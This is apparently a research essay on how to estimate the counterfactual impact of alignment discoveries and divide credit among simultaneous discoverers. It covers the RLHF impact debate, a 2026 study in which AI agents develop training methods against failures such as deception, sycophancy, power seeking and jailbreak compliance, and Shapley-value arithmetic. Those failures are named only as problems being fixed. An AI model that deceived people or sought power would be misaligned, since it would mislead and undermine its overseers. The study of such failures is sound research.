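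But the neglect that lets us measure the delay also makes the discovery less valuable. As the commenter noted, Mendel got priority but doesn't seem to have had much effect. Although he discovered his laws 35 years early, several others had reached them by 1900, and genetics would probably have begun at about the same time without him. Yun's paper may be a milder case of this.

The commenter proposed other kinds of evidence that a discovery was a singleton. Everyone in a small research community might say they had not been close to the discovery, though they might just be gracious, and they can't know what their students would have done a year later. Or a proof might be lost and found decades later, and experts might immediately recognise it as a major advance. Neither kind of evidence is available for recent alignment methods, because almost everything is public and few results are more than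 five years old.

Even a short delay can matter. The same commenter imagined a series of important discoveries, one a year, each depending on the one before and worth $1 billion a year from then on. If someone makes one of them a year early, all the later ones also come a year early, and the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the pattern lasts. This assumes that nothing but the previous discovery holds up the next one, which is often false.

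### An estimate for reinforcement learning from human feedback

At least one developer of an alignment method has publicly tried to estimate the effect of his own work. Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, and some people in AI safety came to think that the research had done harm by making AI more profitable and speeding up its development.

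Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that the effect on overall AI progress was small. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and that powerful AI would arrive perhaps a few days sooner as a result. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

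This is an estimate of the delay to powerful AI. Christiano gave no figure for RLHF itself, but he was sure somebody would have developed it eventually, and thought it "would have got done later when it mattered" commercially.

The main critic in the comments on the post thought that RLHF was most of the reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also doubted that others would have done the same work, because between GPT-3 and ChatGPT no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. That interval was nearly two and a half years, not the year and a half the critic gave, which makes the critic's point stronger.

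Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient assistant and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to arguments against the work. RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence.

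The critic is right about what evidence would help, and it is the same evidence used in the independence check. The belief that a colleague would have continued the work is much weaker evidence than a case where someone unconnected to the group actually developed the method.

The two sides also argued over natural experiments. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences, though another commenter noted that the two versions might also have differed in their original training data. Microsoft then launched an erratic Bing chatbot known as Sydney. The critic took Sydney to be the product of the next-best method, and so as evidence of how much RLHF was worth. But this inference relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and a reply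 argued that Microsoft had done the training badly.

When they put numbers on the delay, they turned out to be closer than the argument suggested.

| What we remove | Estimate by | Delay to powerful AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | The critic | 8 to 16 weeks |

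The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share four weeks or more. That figure doesn't account for the possibility that another team would have developed RLHF a little later, so it is an upper estimate of what removing Christiano would have changed, at least on the critic's other assumptions. All these figures are guesses, and both people had a position to defend.

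Another commenter tried to turn Christiano's argument against him, saying that his work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway and harmful if they would not have. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," and added that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. That is a good answer to the claim of neutrality, but developing a method sooner brings forward its harms as well as its benefits.

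It brings forward the next step only if nothing else is holding that step up, as Christiano recognised. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He expected these to start working on fairly small models and was wrong by a factor of about 100 in size. In symbols,

start of the next step = max(date of the method, date when models are good enough).

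Suppose RLHF arrives in 2017 instead of 2020, but the next step needs models that don't exist until 2021. Getting RLHF three years earlier then doesn't make the next step start any sooner. Christiano said he found this the most compelling argument against his impact.

### How automated researchers change the estimate

So far, only other groups of people could have replaced a missing group. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the research instead. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in a small open model. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

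For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, which could see their scores and improve, whereas the researchers had one attempt each. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while keeping the model's general abilities intact, which made those ideas easy to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't match, rather than as a direct contest. The agents cost about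 $4 an hour, whereas the team paid the researchers $150 an hour.

Even with that allowance, agents could greatly reduce the counterfactual delay. If agents that together find a method ten times a year join the two groups that each find it once a year, the average wait falls from six months to one month. Losing one of the human groups then lengthens the average wait by only 1/11 − 1/12 of a year, or less than three days. The rate of ten is invented, but it may be plausible for a well-defined failure with a reliable score.

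These results don't show that agents would have rediscovered existing methods, because the agents began by reading a survey of the literature and mostly followed it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used a standard family of methods that train on preferred and rejected answers. When the team left out the literature survey in a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%, although this was a single run.

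By the categories used for the autoencoder teams, the agents' methods came at best from a shared ancestor and often from direct reuse. Even without the survey, an agent's training data could have included the published methods. The five agents also share a model, a survey and a forum, so they may all overlook the same thing and should count as far fewer than five independent groups.

The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to pick the starting point. They may still have needed human ideas, because the agents in both sets read the same human literature.

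Agents can move away from the literature when the setup requires it. In two extra runs, the team accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In separate conversational tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A language model's novelty rating is a weak guide to whether a method is new, but the result is some evidence that agents can do more than copy.

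In a proper test of rediscovery, researchers would give agents a model trained only on text from before September 2022. They would describe the problem of neurons that respond to several things, vaguely enough not to give away the answer, and measure how long the agents took to arrive at sparse autoencoders. Repeating the test with a model trained without the neuroscience literature would give a direct estimate of how much that discipline's ideas helped, at least for an agent.

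The experiment with 28 researchers also did not include the first stage of the wait, because people had already named the ten failures and built the benchmarks. If agents make b very large, 1/b approaches zero and almost all of the remaining wait is 1/a, the time until somebody poses the problem. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main weaknesses of their approach, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. For now, a discipline that helps people notice such failures could save more time than one that helps fix them.

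## Dividing credit among simultaneous discoverers

Suppose that two groups discover the same method independently. If we credit each group only with the difference it made, neither gets any credit, because the other would have found the method anyway.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes this point with Newton and Leibniz and also applies it to harm. If ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage, each person can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them.

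Philosophers call such outcomes overdetermined. As Petersson explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to look only at the effects of each single act. A and B together made a difference, even though neither did alone. That gives us a reason to credit the pair but no way to divide the credit between them.

### Four rules and one example

Let T be an earlier paper without which nobody could have found the method. Once T exists, either A or B can find the method. The value v(S) of what a set S of contributors achieves is 1 if S contains T and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise.

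The priority rule gives all the credit to whoever was first. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* quotes a two-part definition from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which the rule rewards achievement rather than effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. If A publishes before B, A gets a credit of 1 and B gets 0. T gets no credit for the method, though it has priority for whatever it established itself.

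Simple counterfactual credit is the loss from removing one contributor:

credit of i = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

Without T there is no method, so T gets 1. Without A there is still B, so A gets 0, and so does B.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to share what several parties produce together. Each contributor's credit is the amount they add when the contributors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

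| Order of arrival | Who completes the method |
| --- | --- |
| T, A, B | A |
| T, B, A | B |
| A, T, B | T |
| A, B, T | T |
| B, T, A | T |
| B, A, T | T |

T completes the method in four of the six orders, so T gets 2/3 and the groups get 1/6 each. In general, with n contributors,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of contributors in S. For A, the only set that matters is the one containing T alone, which gives 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. The orders are imaginary. T can arrive last in the calculation even though the real paper came out first.

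The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each. Sempere considers these conditions natural enough to settle which rule to use.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a contributor came to being decisive:

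degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that contributor. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote already matters and has responsibility 1. In our example, T has responsibility 1. The method depends on A only if we remove B, which is one change, so A has responsibility 1/2. The same is true of B.

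| Rule | T | A | B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority, if A publishes first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple counterfactual credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The counterfactual credits add up to 1 here only by coincidence. They add up to 0 for Newton and Leibniz, and to 2 for two contributors who are both indispensable.

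In the last row, A and B get 1/2 each only if both helped to bring the method about. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because Billy's throw was a backup, but Billy's is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Likewise, if the field took the method from A's paper and would have used B's only as a backup, B's responsibility is 0.

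The Shapley value doesn't depend on who discovered a method first, but it does depend on whether someone copied it. If B only reused A's method, B could not have produced it from T alone, so the method needs both T and A. T and A then get 1/2 each, and B gets nothing. We therefore have to check whether the discoveries were independent before calculating the shares.

A group's share of the credit falls when other groups turn out to have independently found the same thing, even if its own work was just as good. With n interchangeable groups, T gets n/(n + 1) of the credit and each group gets 1/(n(n + 1)). Two groups therefore get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total, while five get 1/30 each, or 1/6 in total.

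### The sparse autoencoder papers

The sparse autoencoder case resembles this example, with *Toy Models* as T and the two papers of autumn 2023 as A and B, but it fits poorly in several ways, each of which changes the numbers.

Both 2023 papers also followed Conjecture's interim report. If we treat the report as a second indispensable paper, each of the 2023 papers completes the method in 2 of the 24 possible orders and so gets 1/12 of the credit. The two earlier papers get 5/12 each.

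But *Toy Models* probably wasn't indispensable, because Yun's team had applied dictionary learning to a transformer without it. Suppose that, in the three-paper version, either 2023 group could have achieved a share q of the value without *Toy Models*, perhaps by finding the method later. Then

T's share = (2/3)(1 − q), and each group's share = 1/6 + q/3.

If q is 0.4, *Toy Models* gets 0.4 of the credit and each group gets 0.3. The value of q depends on the counterfactual delay, which we know only roughly, so these shares are equally uncertain.

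The split also depends on whether we count papers or teams, because Anthropic published both *Toy Models* and the October paper. If we count three papers, Anthropic's two get 5/6 of the credit between them and Cunningham's gets 1/6. If we count two teams, Anthropic gets all the credit because it could have managed alone. Cunningham's team then gets none, even though its paper came out 19 days before Anthropic's October paper.

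Including Conjecture's report makes the split equal again. Sharkey led that report and supervised the Cunningham paper, so we can group those two, just as we group Anthropic's two. Each side then has one indispensable paper and gets half the credit, whether we count four papers or two teams. This is probably the fairest simple split, although it still treats *Toy Models* as indispensable and gives Yun's team no credit.

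### Disciplines as players

The same arithmetic can divide credit among disciplines. Suppose a neuroscientist writes T, a physicist leads A and a computer scientist leads B. If each is trained in only one discipline, removing a discipline removes one contributor. Neuroscience then gets 2/3 of the credit, and physics and computer science get 1/6 each.

If the physicist also has a degree in computer science, the result depends on what they would have done with only one of the degrees.

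| Assumption about the physicist | Neuroscience | Physics | Computer science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed both trainings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either training would have been enough | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| We split the physicist's own 1/6 equally | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

If the physicist needed both physics and computer science, removing computer science removes both groups, so computer science becomes as indispensable as neuroscience. Physics's credit drops to zero, because the physicist can work only when computer science is present, and then the computer scientist could have made the discovery anyway. Simple counterfactual credit changes even more abruptly, with computer science going from 0 to 1. Splitting the physicist's share equally between the two fields doesn't show what would have happened if either had been missing, though it looks like a reasonable compromise.

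This problem arises in the autoencoder case because Sharkey had trained in both neuroscience and data analytics, and we don't know which, if either, mattered for the Conjecture report. Calculating the shares of credit under each assumption and giving the range is better than picking one label for him.

The shares also depend on whether removing neuroscience means removing sparse coding itself or only the neuroscientists who were working in 2022.

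A field's share of the credit also depends on how we group the other fields. In Sempere's example, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations, but only because a government provides the vaccines. The charity gets credit for 250,000 if the government counts as one player, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies. Similarly, if a method needs neuroscience and ten branches of machine learning, neuroscience gets 1/11 of the credit when we list the branches separately and 1/2 when we group them together. Someone could therefore make a discipline look more important by grouping the others into fewer fields.

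### How scientists split credit in practice

Economists have measured how much credit the loser of a race to publish gets. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied the Protein Data Bank, an archive of three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Teams usually upload a structure around the time they submit their paper, and the archive keeps it hidden until publication, typically two to six months later. If a second team uploads a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's becomes public, the second team must have finished without seeing the first team's structure. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

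Winning teams published 88% of the time, and losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish. The losers' work received 21% fewer citations over five years. The loser therefore gets 79 citations for every 100 to the winner, or 44% of the pair's total. In one race, a team in California published a protein structure in *Science* two months before a team in Leiden published it in a less prominent journal. The California paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

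This is much closer to an equal split than to the priority rule. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected worse, predicting that a scooped paper would lose 59% of its citations.

Much of the citation penalty comes from which journal publishes the paper. When both papers came out in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but the difference was only 4% between papers in the same journal. Papers published less than a month apart had no difference in citations, while losers that came out eight months later received about half as many as the winners. The study excluded races that ended less than two weeks apart, and including them would probably make the average split more even.

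A lab's reputation can outweigh priority. When a well-known lab beat a little-known one to a discovery, it received 65% of the citations. When the little-known lab was first, it received only 46%, less than the lab it had beaten.

If alignment research works similarly, the 19 days between the two autoencoder papers should have mattered less than Anthropic's fame. But structural biology differs from alignment in ways that affect how credit is split. A protein has one right structure, so two papers on it are close substitutes. Most structural biologists also rarely share preprints, whereas alignment papers get much of their attention before any journal or conference has decided whether to accept them.

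*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) presents an automated way to find simultaneous discoveries across many fields. It looks for pairs of papers that later authors often cite in the same parenthesis, on the assumption that papers cited this way support the same idea. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) reports that this method found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The paired papers have quite similar texts and close dates, and journals often published them back to back.

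As Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge, pairs of simultaneous discoveries help show why one becomes famous and the other does not. The idea is roughly the same in both, so differences in attention must come largely from other factors, such as the researchers' institutions. But the method can't give an unbiased estimate of the loser's share of the credit because, as Hill and Stein point out, it misses pairs in which one paper took nearly all the citations and cases in which a team gave up. A search of this kind would probably find the two autoencoder papers but not Yun's.

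The first discoverer sometimes doesn't get the credit. James Sakoda developed computer models of segregation in a dissertation about twenty years before Thomas Schelling published a simpler one, and Sakoda's version appeared in print one issue earlier in the same journal. The model is still known as Schelling's. Rubin and Schneider explain such cases by noting that scientists assign credit individually. Each credits whoever they hear about first, and news travels faster from people with more connections. In their simulations, the best-connected discoverers usually got the credit, even though everyone was unbiased and trying to follow the priority rule.

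### Rewarding past work

The best argument for the priority rule, which Strevens makes in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), is that it encourages researchers to spread out across competing approaches.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches. One has a 60% chance of being right and the other 30%, they can't both be right, and a single researcher is enough to succeed with the right one. If all ten choose the better approach, each has a 6% chance of being first. The first to switch would have a 30% chance, so people will keep switching until about seven are on the better approach and three on the other. The chance that somebody succeeds rises from 60% to 90%. If every researcher received the same reward for effort, nobody would have this reason to switch.

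The argument works best when a second success adds little. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the argument assumes findings will replicate, and that the priority rule discourages anyone from checking. In alignment, a second group's success is often valuable because the early evidence for a method tends to come from a few models and tests. The rule also encourages haste. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive protein races uploaded their structures two months faster than scientists working on lower-priority proteins, and that their work was significantly worse.

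Crediting whoever was first is easy when the dates are clear. The dates don't settle who was first with inoculation prompting, because the two groups agreed to publish on the same day. The rule could also have pushed them to race each other, but they instead used the same name for the method and cited each other's work.

For a prize or a history of the field, the Shapley value seems better. It gives credit to both groups and to the paper they built on, and the shares add up to one prize. But someone has to assign a value v(S) to every combination of contributors, including many that never existed. Three contributors make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. A committee could reasonably use the Shapley value to check a rough split, but 5/12 of an award would be too precise a share when nobody knows whether *Toy Models* was indispensable.

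Degrees of responsibility are less useful for dividing a prize because they don't add up to one, but they do seem to fit how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes experiments in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their judgements better than simple counterfactuals did. This may be why, if A and B each feel that "half responsible" is about right. But a rule that matches people's intuitions isn't necessarily a good way to divide a prize.

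### Choosing what to work on

Among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, the argument has mostly been about decisions. Sempere thinks that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can end up doing less good together. For example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P produces 15 units of good if both give their money to it, and nothing otherwise. Each could instead fund a separate project worth 10. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which is more than 10, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. The Shapley value of giving to P is only 7.5 each, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to fund the separate projects.

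Critics replied that this goes wrong once Bob has already paid. Alice can then complete P and get 15, or fund the other project and get 10. If she compares her Shapley shares, 7.5 and 10, she funds the other project and produces 5 less. A defender answered that Bob's payment is now part of the situation, so Alice is the only player left and her Shapley value for completing P is 15. That is correct, but with only one player the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value, so using it adds nothing to the counterfactual calculation.

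*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) argues for counterfactuals with an example from Parfit. Four people are needed to save 100 lives, and three have already decided to go. The fourth could instead save 50 other people alone. An equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, fewer than 50, but the fourth person should obviously join, because otherwise the 100 people die.

The essay argues that apparent counterexamples disappear when people think carefully about what the others will do. This is true of each person's choice, but the group can still end up with a worse outcome than it could have had. Suppose each of the four could save 50 people alone, and each correctly expects the other three to join the rescue. Each is right to join, but together they save 100 people when they could have saved 200. If the four talk to each other, they can choose the best plan without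 dividing any credit. Some supporters of Shapley values think the values still help when there are too many people to coordinate, or when other funders will change their plans in response. At least one supporter later conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for this.

A commenter on the essay distinguished the question of how to share credit from the question of how to decide what to do. For a researcher choosing a project, the right question is how much their work would raise the chance that someone finds the method. The answer is rarely zero, because the researcher doesn't know in advance who will succeed. If A and B each have an independent 50% chance of finding a method, A's effort raises the chance that at least one of them finds it from 50% to 75%. A can therefore be right to start even if B later succeeds too and A's work turns out to have made no difference.

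### Funding a field

A funder has to estimate how much one more team would add. Suppose a method is worth $8 million, each team costs $1.5 million, and each has an independent 50% chance of finding it.

| Teams | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | $4 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 75% | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million |
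| 3 | 87.5% | $7 million | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |

The best number of teams is two. If the funder already supports three, each adds only $1 million given the other two, which is less than the $1.5 million it costs. Judged by Shapley value, all three would still look worth keeping, because each has a value of about $2.3 million. Counterfactual credit correctly shows that cutting one team is worthwhile, but a careless funder might use it to justify cutting all three, which would save $4.5 million and lose $7 million. The funder has to cut one team and then recalculate.

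Likewise, a Shapley share of 2/3 for neuroscience would measure its contribution to one past method, not what another neuroscientist would add to the next one. Past shares can still help in designing prizes. If researchers expect the credit to go to whoever solves a problem first, few will spend a year posing one clearly. A prize that gave papers like *Toy Models* a large share could encourage researchers to write more of them.
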